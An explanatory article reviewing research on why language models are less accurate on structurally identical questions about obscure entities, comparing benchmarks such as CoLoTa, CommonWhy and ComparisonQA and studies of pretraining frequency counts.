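# Why language models answer structurally identical questions inconsistently when entities are less familiar

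## What the inconsistency is and how it could arise

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can correctly answer a question about famous people but fail one about obscure people that requires the same reasoning. *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025), a collection of test questions, includes such a pair. The first question asks whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were presidents. Many models easily work out that they could not, since Mitterrand left office in 1995 and Obama entered it in 2009. The second asks whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members. The models tested, including OpenAI's o1, invented facts and drew faulty conclusions more often on obscure questions like the second.

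The facts are public. Liau sat on the Yunlin County council in Taiwan from 2018 to 2022, according to OpenSanctions, a database that covers politicians. Raggi joined Rome's city council in 2013 and was the city's mayor from June 2016 to October 2021.

### One rule, different names

Without the names, both questions read: could A and B have met while both held office R? The letters mark slots. Whatever fills them, the steps stay the same: find the dates between which A held the office, find the dates for B, and check whether the two periods overlap. They overlap when

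max(start of A, start of B) ≤ min(end of A, end of B).

For the presidents the later start is 2009 and the earlier end is 1995, so the condition fails. For the council members the later start is 2018 and the earlier end is 2021, so it holds, provided that Raggi's years as mayor count as council membership. (The mayor of Rome sits on the city council by virtue of the office, so there is a good case that they do.)

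Questions are structurally identical when they come from the same template or inference rule, need the same steps in the same order, and differ only in what fills the slots. The slots usually hold entities, which are particular named things such as people, places, organisations, drugs or films. In CoLoTa, every question comes with its inference rule, written as a logical formula that lists the conditions that together imply the answer. Some conditions state a property (A held office R), and others compare values (A's term began before B's ended).

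*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) builds its questions from general rules. A typical rule is that a person needs no visa to visit a museum in their own country. A search of Wikidata, a free online database of facts, then finds real entities that satisfy the rule's conditions. The familiar and unfamiliar halves of the question set use the same rules. Comparing two entities is simpler still, and *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a single short algorithm. To decide whether France or Brazil is larger, the algorithm looks up the area of each and returns the country with the higher value.

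Real pairs do not always meet the definition exactly. The council question changes the office as well as the people, and it involves a point about Rome's municipal government that has no counterpart in the question about presidents. The original version of another CoLoTa question is whether someone in Tokyo could take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The altered version is whether someone in Victor Povzner's hometown could take one to the Jamjuree Art Gallery. The model must now find the hometown (Vaughan) and then its country (Canada). This is a two-hop question, which chains two facts through an unnamed middle entity, called the bridge entity (here, Vaughan). A model that passes the Tokyo version and fails the other may have failed because of the added step rather than the less familiar names.

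Structurally identical questions can also differ in how many right answers they have. In CommonWhy's answer, the politician Katarina Barley needs no visa for Britain because she is German, but her British citizenship is an equally good reason. Most Germans who could replace her in the question are not British citizens.

### What a model learns from text

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The model learns both facts and rules from these predictions, but the corpus contains far more examples of some than of others. Sentences that compare dates occur with thousands of different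 names, and each helps the model learn the same rule. The dates of Liau's term, however, appear in few documents, and text about other councillors does not help the model predict them.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, similarly distinguish regularities such as spelling from arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. They derive a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the corpus, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

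Rare facts are plentiful because names in text have a heavy-tailed, or Zipfian, distribution. In the textbook case, the name at rank r occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common name. Head entities are the few that are mentioned very often, and long-tail entities are the many that are mentioned rarely. The spread is wide even among countries. Chan and colleagues found 441 million occurrences of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the corpus they searched. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines head entities as the most popular ones that together account for a third of total popularity. On the film site IMDb, 767 titles, about 0.01% of all titles, received the first third of all votes, while some 7.5 million titles share the last third.

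Most developers keep their training data private, so researchers can rarely count how often an entity's name appears in it. Instead, they estimate this with a popularity proxy, such as the entity's Wikipedia page views or the number of facts Wikidata holds about it. CoLoTa and CommonWhy both use the Wikidata count.

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested page views as a stand-in for how often an entity appears in training data. They compared page views with true counts for 2,000 entities in the 7.4-trillion-token open corpus of the OLMo 3 models. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.76 across all entities and 0.10 among the rarest. The 0.76 overstates how well page views track the counts, because the sample contained only the 200 most frequent and 200 least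 frequent of 5,000 candidates for each type of entity. The 0.10 may understate it, because entities chosen for their low counts differ less in frequency, which leaves less of an order to recover.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) also finds that page views correlate, at 0.70 on average, with the probability that 22 models assign to an entity's name. But the proxies correlate only weakly with one another. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares page views, mentions in a sample of Wikipedia articles and links in a graph of facts, and finds rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.35. The broadcaster ESPN, for example, has many links in the graph but only one mention in the sampled articles. A proxy can therefore separate famous entities from obscure ones, but it doesn't reliably show which of two obscure entities appeared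 more often in a model's training data.

Researchers look beyond how often a single name appears. Because a sentence that conveys a fact usually mentions two things, they also look at co-occurrence, the appearance of two words or names near each other in text. A model's training text may have often mentioned Raggi near "mayor" but seldom near "council member". Co-occurrence is hard to count accurately. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) gives the example of an article that links the quarterback Josh Allen to the Buffalo Bills. The article also calls the team "Buffalo" and "the team", and uses "Buffalo" for the city. Searching for "Buffalo Bills" therefore misses some mentions of the team, while searching for "Buffalo" also counts mentions of the city.

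### Three explanations

An accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between matched questions about familiar and unfamiliar entities. It could have at least three causes, which can occur together.

The model may lack the facts it needs or fail to retrieve them. Both questions in the opening pair are closed-book, meaning that the model must answer from what it learned in training, without documents or search. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which contrasts such questions with the older practice of giving the model a passage to read. A wrong answer to a closed-book question doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures into encoding and recall. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in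 its original context, for instance by completing the Wikipedia passage that contains it. Recall means producing the fact when asked in other ways. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but be unable to name the band that played its first gig there.

The model may also have the facts but not use them. It may fail to combine separately known facts to reach an answer (composition), or it may replace that reasoning with a shortcut based on a surface cue, such as which entity is more famous. France appears in text more often than Brazil, so a model that picks the more frequent name will call France larger. This cue works fairly well across countries because big countries get more mentions, but Chan and colleagues put the correlation between area and frequency at only 0.62 (on logarithmic scales), so the cue is still wrong in many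 cases. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families for the lengths of rivers and, separately, which of two rivers was longer. The models often chose the wrong river even though their own figures implied the right one. Written reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers (also called chain of thought or thinking), can counteract this because the model states the facts before choosing. It does not solve the whole problem, since Toroghi and colleagues prompted every model for written reasoning in CoLoTa and still found a gap.

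The remaining possibility is that the reasoning procedure itself works less well on unfamiliar words. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which training has adjusted many times for common names and few times for rare ones. Rare names are also often split into several tokens. A procedure learned from names like Obama and France might therefore handle rare names less reliably, even when all the dates are given. Of the three possibilities, this is the most troubling for anyone who hopes that models learn general rules, because it would mean that the rule still partly depends on the words the model learned it from.

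The natural way to isolate this last possibility is to state every fact in the question. A researcher gives the model the four dates, asks whether the terms overlap, and checks whether the names still make a difference. In *NanoKnow* (2026), which studies the small nanochat models, every version becomes much more accurate when it receives a passage that contains the answer. Much of those models' closed-book shortfall therefore comes from lacking access to the fact, though a model can also copy the answer from such a passage. A full prompt also doesn't stop a model from using what it learned in training. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work from 2023 on judging whether one statement follows from another, in which models could rely on whether the conclusion was familiar from training instead of on the premise. A gap that remains when the prompt contains every fact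 may therefore reflect this shortcut as well as a weaker procedure.

### How small recall errors add up

An invented example shows how far missing facts alone can go. Suppose a yes-or-no question needs three facts, as the taxi question does (the hometown, its country and the gallery's country). Suppose a model recalls each fact about familiar entities with probability 0.95 and each fact about unfamiliar ones with probability 0.75. All three facts are then available in 0.95³, or 86%, of the familiar questions and in 0.75³, or 42%, of the unfamiliar ones. When the model has all three it always draws the right conclusion. When any is missing it guesses, and half the guesses are right. With recall probability p and n facts, accuracy is

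pⁿ + ½(1 − pⁿ) = ½(1 + pⁿ),

which for three facts gives 93% against 71%. The inference step is flawless in both cases. The gap also changes with the number of facts:

| Facts needed | Familiar (p = 0.95) | Unfamiliar (p = 0.75) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 87.5% | 10 |
| 3 | 93% | 71% | 22 |
| 5 | 89% | 62% | 27 |

Recall alone makes the gap in this example widen as questions need more steps, though the pattern looks like a failure of multi-step reasoning. The 22-point gap falls within the range of drops on the question-answering half of CoLoTa, which ran from 15 to 27 points. But the recall rates above are made up, so the similarity is not evidence about CoLoTa.

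The calculation assumes that the three recalls are independent. If they succeeded or failed together, all three facts would be available 95% and 75% of the time, and the gap would shrink to 10 points. The calculation also assumes that a model missing any fact has no information about the answer. In practice, two of the three facts may be enough to determine it, or a confident false memory may lead to the wrong answer. Finally, the calculation assumes that the model guesses when it lacks a fact. This is realistic, since Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but not lower it. In CoLoTa, o1 gave a definite answer to at least 94% of the obscure questions. If a model instead said "I don't know" whenever it lacked a fact, and this counted as an error, it would score 86% and 42%, and the gap would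 double.

Suppose instead that the model recalls every fact, but its inference step works in only 86% of the familiar cases and 42% of the unfamiliar ones, and the model guesses in the rest. Accuracy again comes to 93% and 71%. An accuracy gap alone therefore does not show whether a model reasons worse about unfamiliar entities. To find out, a researcher has to ask for the three facts one at a time or write them into the question.

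## Benchmarks that swap famous entities for obscure ones

The most direct way to measure an accuracy gap is to replace famous entities with obscure ones and compare the scores. The benchmarks CoLoTa, CommonWhy and ComparisonQA do this on a large scale. The gaps range from under one percentage point to 42 for language models working on their own, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers built the pairs.

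### How CoLoTa pairs its questions

CoLoTa contains 3,300 items, half yes-or-no questions and half claims to mark true or false. Toroghi and colleagues adapted the questions from StrategyQA and the claims from CREAK, two collections published in 2021. Crowd workers had written each item in those collections by starting from a given entity, usually a famous one. Toroghi and colleagues kept only items whose facts two annotators could independently find in Wikidata, and favoured items that needed many reasoning steps.

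For each item, they searched Wikidata for entities with properties similar to the original's, then randomly picked one with far fewer recorded facts. They annotated every finished item with the facts it needs, its inference rule and an ordered list of reasoning steps. One example question is whether most people in New York would be wearing jackets on Rajyavardhan Rathore's birthday. Answering it requires Rathore's date of birth from Wikidata and common knowledge about New York's weather.

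The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta. Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering, with either no worked examples (zero-shot) or two (few-shot). All five did worse on the obscure items. In the zero-shot condition, o1's accuracy fell from 88% to 67% on questions and from 93% to 71% on claims. Llama's accuracy on claims fell from 84% to 42%.

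Accuracy here counts "I don't know" as an error, so it can fall because of more wrong answers or more refusals. Toroghi and colleagues also report the answer rate, the share of items a model answers. Subtracting accuracy from the answer rate gives the share of wrong answers. The table shows zero-shot results in percent, with results for the original items before each arrow and for the obscure ones after it.

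| Model | Questions: right | Questions: wrong | Questions: no answer | Claims: right | Claims: wrong | Claims: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 88 → 67 | 12 → 30 | 0 → 3 | 93 → 71 | 6 → 28 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-4o | 83 → 64 | 17 → 33 | 0 → 3 | 92 → 72 | 8 → 25 | 0 → 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76 → 52 | 24 → 36 | 0 → 12 | 93 → 58 | 6 → 28 | 1 → 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73 → 52 | 27 → 47 | 0 → 1 | 92 → 66 | 8 → 34 | 0 → 0 |
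| Llama-3.3-70B | 65 → 50 | 21 → 20 | 14 → 30 | 84 → 42 | 13 → 29 | 3 → 29 |

The same fall in accuracy can thus come from very different behaviour. Almost all of o1's loss comes from new wrong answers. Llama's loss on questions comes entirely from refusals, and its share of wrong answers drops by a point. On claims, Llama loses 42 points, the most of the five models, and 26 of those points are refusals. Llama has the lowest accuracy on obscure questions but also gives the fewest wrong answers to them, and declining to answer is a reasonable response to a missing fact. Gemini answers 99% of the obscure questions and gets 52% right, which is about what random guessing would achieve if "yes" and "no" were equally common.

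### Whether the reasoning itself gets worse

Toroghi and colleagues conclude that obscure entities lead to more reasoning errors as well as more false facts. To support this, they graded responses from o1 and GPT-3.5 by hand. The factuality score is the share of individual facts in a response that Wikidata supports. For the reasoning score, a response passes only if every step follows logically from the steps before it. A false premise doesn't cost a response its reasoning point, so in principle this score isolates the inference. The zero-shot scores, in percent, were:

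| Model | Questions: factuality | Questions: reasoning | Claims: factuality | Claims: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95 → 69 | 100 → 83 | 99 → 63 | 100 → 88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63 → 54 | 90 → 89 | 76 → 59 | 93 → 91 |

The paper reports that o1 lost 26 points for factuality and 22 for reasoning on claims, but its scores show losses of 36 and 12. With worked examples, o1's reasoning score fell by 16 points on questions and 15 on claims, while GPT-3.5's fell by 2 and 1, respectively.

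Oddly, only the stronger model, o1, reasons noticeably worse on the obscure items, where even GPT-3.5 outscores it. If rare names disrupted inference in general, they should disrupt it in GPT-3.5 too. Response length could be part of the explanation, since one bad step fails the whole response. If 98% of steps are sound, a five-step response passes about 90% of the time and a ten-step response about 82%. So o1 would score lower if it wrote longer arguments about people it knew little about. Toroghi and colleagues don't report response lengths, so this explanation can't be checked against their results. They also don't report how many responses they graded, so it is unclear how much of these differences is due to chance.

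A missing fact can also look like a logical error. Toroghi and colleagues illustrate faulty reasoning with a response in which GPT-3.5 inferred that the director of a biographical film was unlikely to fast during Ramadan because the film's subject was an Orthodox Christian. The inference is bad, but a model that could recall the director's religion would not have needed to guess it from the subject's, so the error probably began as a gap in knowledge.

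The factuality score has a different weakness, because the graders checked responses against Wikidata. *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark for turning database entries into sentences, notes that Wikidata holds many statements about a few entities and few about most. CoLoTa deliberately uses obscure entities about which Wikidata holds little, so a true statement about Liau Hiok-hian's career may count as unsupported because nobody has entered it. Reference material often doesn't contradict the statements it fails to support. In one of the tests of GPT-5.4 in *Beyond Questions* (2026), it supported 70.9% of the model's statements, contradicted 10.6% and did neither for the other 18.5%. The fall in o1's factuality score therefore probably overstates how much more the model invents about obscure entities.

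Toroghi and colleagues changed the questions as well as the names, rewording many items to remove vague phrasing and hidden assumptions. "Could Tom Cruise explain mental auditing?" became a question about whether Julia Nickson-Soul is likely to be familiar with it. The claim "All nuns act in holy ways" became "Léocadie Gascoin considered her job to be holy." The original nun claim included no famous entity, so a difference in accuracy between its two versions has little to do with fame.

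Rewording alone may not matter much. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured whether 36 models recognised 136 names under four phrasings of the same question. The entity accounted for 53% of the variation in the results and the phrasing for almost none. But that experiment tested only recognition, and many of CoLoTa's rewrites change what the question asks as well as how it is phrased. Clearer wording should make the obscure items easier, narrowing the measured gap, while added steps should widen it. The taxi question gained a step when a person's hometown replaced Tokyo, and another item asks whether the name of the city where Francesco Renzi was born (Florence) is also a common human name. Each extra fact a model must recall lowers accuracy even when the inference is flawless, as in the earlier calculation of how recall errors add up.

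Memorised test questions could also widen the gap. StrategyQA and CREAK had been public for years when Toroghi and colleagues ran their tests, so the original items and their answers may have been in the models' training data. Four of the five models scored 92% or 93% on the original claims, and memorisation could explain part of those scores.

Letting a model look up the facts is a better check on its reasoning. Klein and Ohnemus (2025), in *ARK-V1*, connected several models to Wikidata and gave them 200 CoLoTa questions. The model names an entity, chooses one of the relations that Wikidata records for it, reads the matching facts and writes a reasoning step. It then continues or answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 76.5% of the questions and got 96% of those right. GPT-5 Mini answered 77% and got 95% of those right. Working from memory, o1 got 69% right of the questions it answered about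 obscure entities.

These models could therefore reason correctly about obscure people and places once they had the facts, at least when they answered. The questions they skipped may have been harder, which would make the 95% and 96% too high. If they had guessed on those questions and got half of them right, both would have scored about 85% overall, close to o1's 88% on the original questions. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and Klein and Ohnemus did not test the famous versions. Still, it suggests that missing facts explain most of the gap on the question half of CoLoTa.

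Klein and Ohnemus also found items that are hard for reasons unrelated to knowledge. One asks whether Maria de Ventadorn, who lived in the 12th century, could have spoken to someone 100 miles away. The official answer is no, because there were no telephones. Two models answered yes because she could have sent a messenger, and another thought the question was whether people that far away shared her language. Such flaws lower the score on the obscure items, and it isn't known whether the originals have as many.

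### The same rules in both halves

CommonWhy removes several of these problems by drawing its familiar and obscure questions from the same rules. Toroghi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 rules taken from StrategyQA, CREAK and CoLoTa and asked it for similar ones. They kept only the rules that two annotators both accepted. They then used these rules to build 15,000 "why" questions, which they split in half by the number of Wikidata facts about the entities.

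GPT-4o judged whether each response matched one of the accepted explanations. The gaps were far smaller than in CoLoTa:

| Model | Familiar half (%) | Obscure half (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.51 | 67.93 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.49 | 57.09 | 3.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.21 | 43.83 | 2.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.43 | 39.20 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.60 | 40.89 | 0.71 |

With 7,500 questions in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of about one and a half points. The gaps for o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are within that margin, so neither model shows a clear effect. The gaps for GPT-5.1 and Llama are well outside it. But answers to questions built from the same rule tend to be right or wrong together, so the true margin is somewhat wider.

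The smaller gaps on CommonWhy must come largely from differences between the benchmarks, not just from newer models, because Llama-3.3-70B was tested on both. Its zero-shot accuracy dropped by 15 points on CoLoTa's questions and by 42 on CoLoTa's claims, but by only 4 on CommonWhy.

One plausible reason for the smaller gap is that both halves of CommonWhy use the same rules, so the obscure half no longer contains extra steps. But the two halves also differ less in popularity. In CoLoTa, each replacement entity has far fewer recorded facts than the original. CommonWhy's equal split puts every entity in one half or the other, including the many of middling fame, so an entity just above the dividing line counts as familiar while one almost as well known, just below it, counts as obscure. Including such cases in the average shrinks the gap even if truly obscure entities cause serious trouble.

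The task also matters, because a "why" question indicates that its premise is true. A model has to work out whether Katarina Barley needs a visa for Britain, but when asked why she doesn't need one, it can offer a likely reason. Some questions hardly depend on the obscure entity. One example is why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. A model can give one of the accepted answers, that Choi did not become president through a public election, without knowing anything about An.

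Errors by the judge could hide some of the gap, but not most of it. If GPT-4o misjudges a share e of responses at random, every gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. A judge that errs 10% of the time would reduce a 20-point gap to 16 points. It would have to err more than 40% of the time to reduce that gap to GPT-5.1's 3.4 points.

The list of accepted answers, by contrast, probably favors familiar entities. Annotators added explanations that they found in Wikidata, which holds more about familiar entities, so responses about them have more chances to match. Wikidata's sparser coverage of obscure entities may also explain the results of KGR, a method that corrects a model's statements against Wikidata. KGR raised GPT-5.1's score from 60.5% to 62.3% on the familiar half but lowered it from 57.1% to 56.2% on the obscure half.

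CommonWhy therefore gives good reason to doubt that CoLoTa's largest gaps come from obscurity alone, but it does not show that the effect of obscurity is only a few points. Researchers could use its data for a sharper test by comparing only the most and least popular tenths of the questions, with the same rules in both groups. This would restore a strong contrast in popularity while keeping the control.

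### One question, two entities

In *COMPARISONQA*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about a popular entity and an obscure one. They objected that earlier studies had asked different questions about the two, so the questions could also differ in difficulty. Both entities in a pair come from the same category in DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. The popular one has more than 185 recorded relationships (628 on average), and the obscure one has fewer than 107 (76 on average).

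For each pair of entities, GPT-4o-mini wrote one question that fits both, with a blank for the name, and then a right answer and three wrong ones for each entity. This produced 283,455 shared questions. Three postgraduate students checked a sample of 200 and judged 95.5% of them sound for both entities. About 9% of the sound ones could still be guessed from a cue in the wording. GPT-4o-mini's instructions include an example of such a cue to avoid. If the question is where the Sydney O-Class Tram ran, and only one option mentions Sydney, a model can pick that option from the name alone.

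All 16 models did worse on the less frequent entities. With worked examples, GPT-4o fell from 93.9% to 86.5%, GPT-4o-mini from 84.8% to 72.8% and Llama-3 8B from 75.6% to 61.0%. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the drops were barely smaller, at 6.9 points for GPT-4o and 11.9 for GPT-4o-mini. That makes sense if the questions mostly test recall of a particular fact, which involves few steps to write out.

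GPT-4o's gap was 7.4 points on ComparisonQA and 19 points on CoLoTa, whose questions usually need several facts. As a rough estimate, if a model without the fact picks one of the four options at random, GPT-4o's ComparisonQA scores imply that it recalled 92% of the facts about frequent entities and 82% of those about infrequent ones. For yes-or-no questions that need three facts, the formula from the earlier example gives scores of 89% and 78%, a gap of about 11 points. The loss of single facts that ComparisonQA measures would therefore be enough to produce more than half of GPT-4o's gap on CoLoTa, even if its inference were no worse. The rest could come from more obscure entities, longer questions, flawed items or worse reasoning.

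Zong and colleagues also designed a stricter, two-round test to catch lucky guesses. In the first round, the model answers the multiple-choice question. The researchers separately measure how uncertain the model is about the right answer when it sees no other options, using the probability it assigns to the text for open models and the confidence it states for GPT-4o. The model gets the point if it chose the right answer and was confident about it, and no point if it chose a wrong answer and was uncertain about the right one. If it was right but uncertain, or wrong but confident about the right answer, the question goes to a second round, where the model must judge each of the four options true or false and gets the point only if all four judgements are correct.

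| Model | First round: frequent | First round: infrequent | Gap | Second round: frequent | Second round: infrequent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.94 | 86.54 | 7.40 | 79.85 | 55.94 | 23.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.78 | 72.76 | 12.02 | 71.00 | 38.25 | 32.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.74 | 69.09 | 10.65 | 72.23 | 55.04 | 17.20 |

Zong and colleagues interpret the wider gaps as a sign that the models know infrequent facts less firmly. That is probably true, but the scoring exaggerates the effect because requiring four correct judgements in a row magnifies small differences in accuracy. A model that judges 95% of statements correctly would pass all four about 81% of the time if its errors were independent, and one that judges 85% correctly would pass about 52% of the time. The test may also be stricter for infrequent entities. Models are less certain about them, so if one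 threshold applies to both kinds of entity, more of the right answers about infrequent entities have to pass the second round. The first-round gap is the better estimate of how much accuracy depends on the entity.

Even that figure has a weakness, because the members of a pair share a question but not a set of options. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* kept the question and the right answer fixed and changed only how famous the wrong options were. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 67.3% when every wrong option was less popular than the right one and 58.7% when every wrong option was more popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. Both drops are larger than GPT-4o's first-round gap on ComparisonQA. The effect was less consistent in smaller models, and Llama-3-8B's accuracy hardly changed. Zong and colleagues controlled the length of ComparisonQA's options but not their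 popularity, so if questions about obscure entities tend to have obscure right answers and better-known wrong ones, the options account for some of the benchmark's gap.

### Tests on models from 2026

None of the three benchmarks has published results for the strongest models of December 2026. The closest results are in *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in 2026, on entities from technology, tennis and acting. It scored entities by page views, number of references and article length, and compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth of those whose Wikipedia articles had at least 15 sentences. Each multiple-choice question names an entity, gives one fact about it and asks for another. Both models could write out their reasoning before answering.

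| Field | GPT-5.4: popular | GPT-5.4: niche | Claude Sonnet 4.6: popular | Claude Sonnet 4.6: niche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 97.59 | 89.06 | 98.76 | 91.59 |
| Tennis | 93.39 | 85.08 | 93.39 | 84.78 |
| Acting | 96.82 | 77.56 | 99.14 | 78.42 |

The gap between popular and niche entities is 7 to 9 points in technology and tennis and about 20 in acting. Popularity still mattered to these models, even for entities with fairly long Wikipedia articles. But the questions share only a form, and their facts come from whatever each article contains, so they are not true pairs. A minor actor's article may mention only a small role in a forgotten series, while a star's mentions a famous award. The acting questions also draw on only 20 popular actors and 104 niche ones, so a few unusual cases could shift the result.

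### What a swap can show

Well-matched pairs of questions show that a model's accuracy depends on which entity is named, and they measure how large the gap is. Whatever its cause, the gap matters to anyone who relies on a model for questions about minor companies or local politicians, and it makes scores on famous entities a poor guide to performance on the rest. ComparisonQA provides the best evidence because it asks the same question about two entities that differ greatly in familiarity, though it mostly tests recall. CoLoTa tests more reasoning but matches its questions less closely.

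Swapping a famous entity for an obscure one does not isolate the effect of how often a name appeared in training. Researchers cannot change how famous a given entity is, so they have to compare different entities, which also differ in other ways. CoLoTa's published examples replace figures such as Barack Obama and Tom Cruise with people from Taiwan, Iran, Poland and India, among other places. Much of the web text about these people may be in languages that make up a small part of a model's training text. Their names may also be harder to match to the right person because sources spell them in several ways.

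A closed-book pair also does not show why the model failed. CoLoTa's annotations could help because they list the facts behind every step. A researcher could keep only the pairs for which the model supplies every listed fact when asked. Any remaining gap would then come from how the model uses facts it can recall. Names still seem to matter even when the prompt supplies the facts. In *MemoReason* (2026), every model did worse when fictitious entities replaced the real ones in a document and the answers changed to match.

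## Counts of names and word combinations in training text

When a developer publishes a model's pretraining corpus, researchers can count how often a name appears in it instead of relying on popularity as a proxy. Accuracy usually rises with the count, most clearly on questions that ask for a single fact. Results on reasoning tests are harder to interpret, partly because many of the models with public training data reason poorly.

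### How researchers count

The training data of the strongest models is private as of December 2026, so researchers study open models such as BLOOM, OLMo, GPT-J and Pythia. The last two were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of mostly English text. Researchers index a model's training text, count how often the terms in each test question appear in it, group the questions by count and compare the model's accuracy across the groups.

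To index the OLMo 3 corpus, Mozafari and colleagues needed seven days on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each, and about 100 terabytes of storage. They also had to search for each entity's aliases. Some aliases are ordinary words, such as "us" for the United States in Wikidata, so they had GPT-4.1 remove the ambiguous ones.

Counting co-occurrences requires a rule for how close two terms must be. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) counts two terms as co-occurring when they appear within five words of each other. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counts the documents that mention both. A five-word window misses facts spread over two sentences, while document counts can include names that a long document mentions for unrelated reasons.

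Researchers can use counts from an open corpus to estimate those in a closed model's training text. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3, and found that five corpora ranked trivia questions in much the same order by the number of relevant documents (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). Most of those questions had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, though, so the agreement may not extend to obscure facts. Researchers can also prompt a model to compare the popularity of entities. When Mozafari and colleagues did this with OLMo-3.1-32B, using pairs of entities, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.80 with the true counts. Among the rarest entities the correlation was only 0.31, though page views correlated even less with the counts.

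### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Razeghi and colleagues began with arithmetic, where the rule is the same for every number. They gave GPT-J-6B, a model from 2021, questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", usually after a few solved examples. The first number was below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. For each first number they averaged accuracy over all the second numbers, then defined the performance gap as

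accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

They calculated the gap in three ways, using counts of the first number alone, of the two numbers together, and of the first number together with the correct answer. In some tests they replaced "times" or "plus" with "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the examples. The table gives accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

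| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy | Gap: first number | Gap: both numbers | Gap: first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication, written "#" | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Addition, written "#" | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 49.9 |

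Frequency is probably not the only reason for these very large gaps. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Comparing 24 with 23 is fairer because they are almost the same size. GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher with 24, which is the more frequent number.

Even the rare numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, so GPT-J had plenty of chances to learn the words themselves, but it may have lacked examples of particular products. The multiplication gap is largest when the count includes the answer, as one would expect if the model partly remembered products from text instead of calculating them.

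With 16 examples, GPT-J converted decades to years with 100% accuracy for both common and rare numbers. The rule is to add a zero, and the model evidently learned it for every number tested. When converting years to months, it reached 56.7% accuracy, with a gap of 58.7 points between common and rare numbers. The gaps on these conversion tasks are noisy because each task had at most 100 questions, so a tenth of them is at most ten. For weeks to days, the gap fell from 71 points to 22 when the number of examples rose from 8 to 16, while accuracy stayed at 28%. Razeghi and colleagues state that they make no causal claim.

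### Word frequencies across whole benchmarks

Later work extends the idea from numbers to all the words in a test. *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) studies how pretraining affects performance through the popularity of words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports its result as a correlation between task performance and the popularity of the words in test items, but objects that such analyses use finished models, which differ in size and training method as well as training text.

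Kim and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters, using the same method on four public corpora: C4, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText. They measured how well the words of each corpus match those of each benchmark by the cross-entropy

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is the same share in the corpus. A lower value means a closer match. If one corpus scores one bit lower than another, the benchmark's words are on average (geometrically) twice as common in it.

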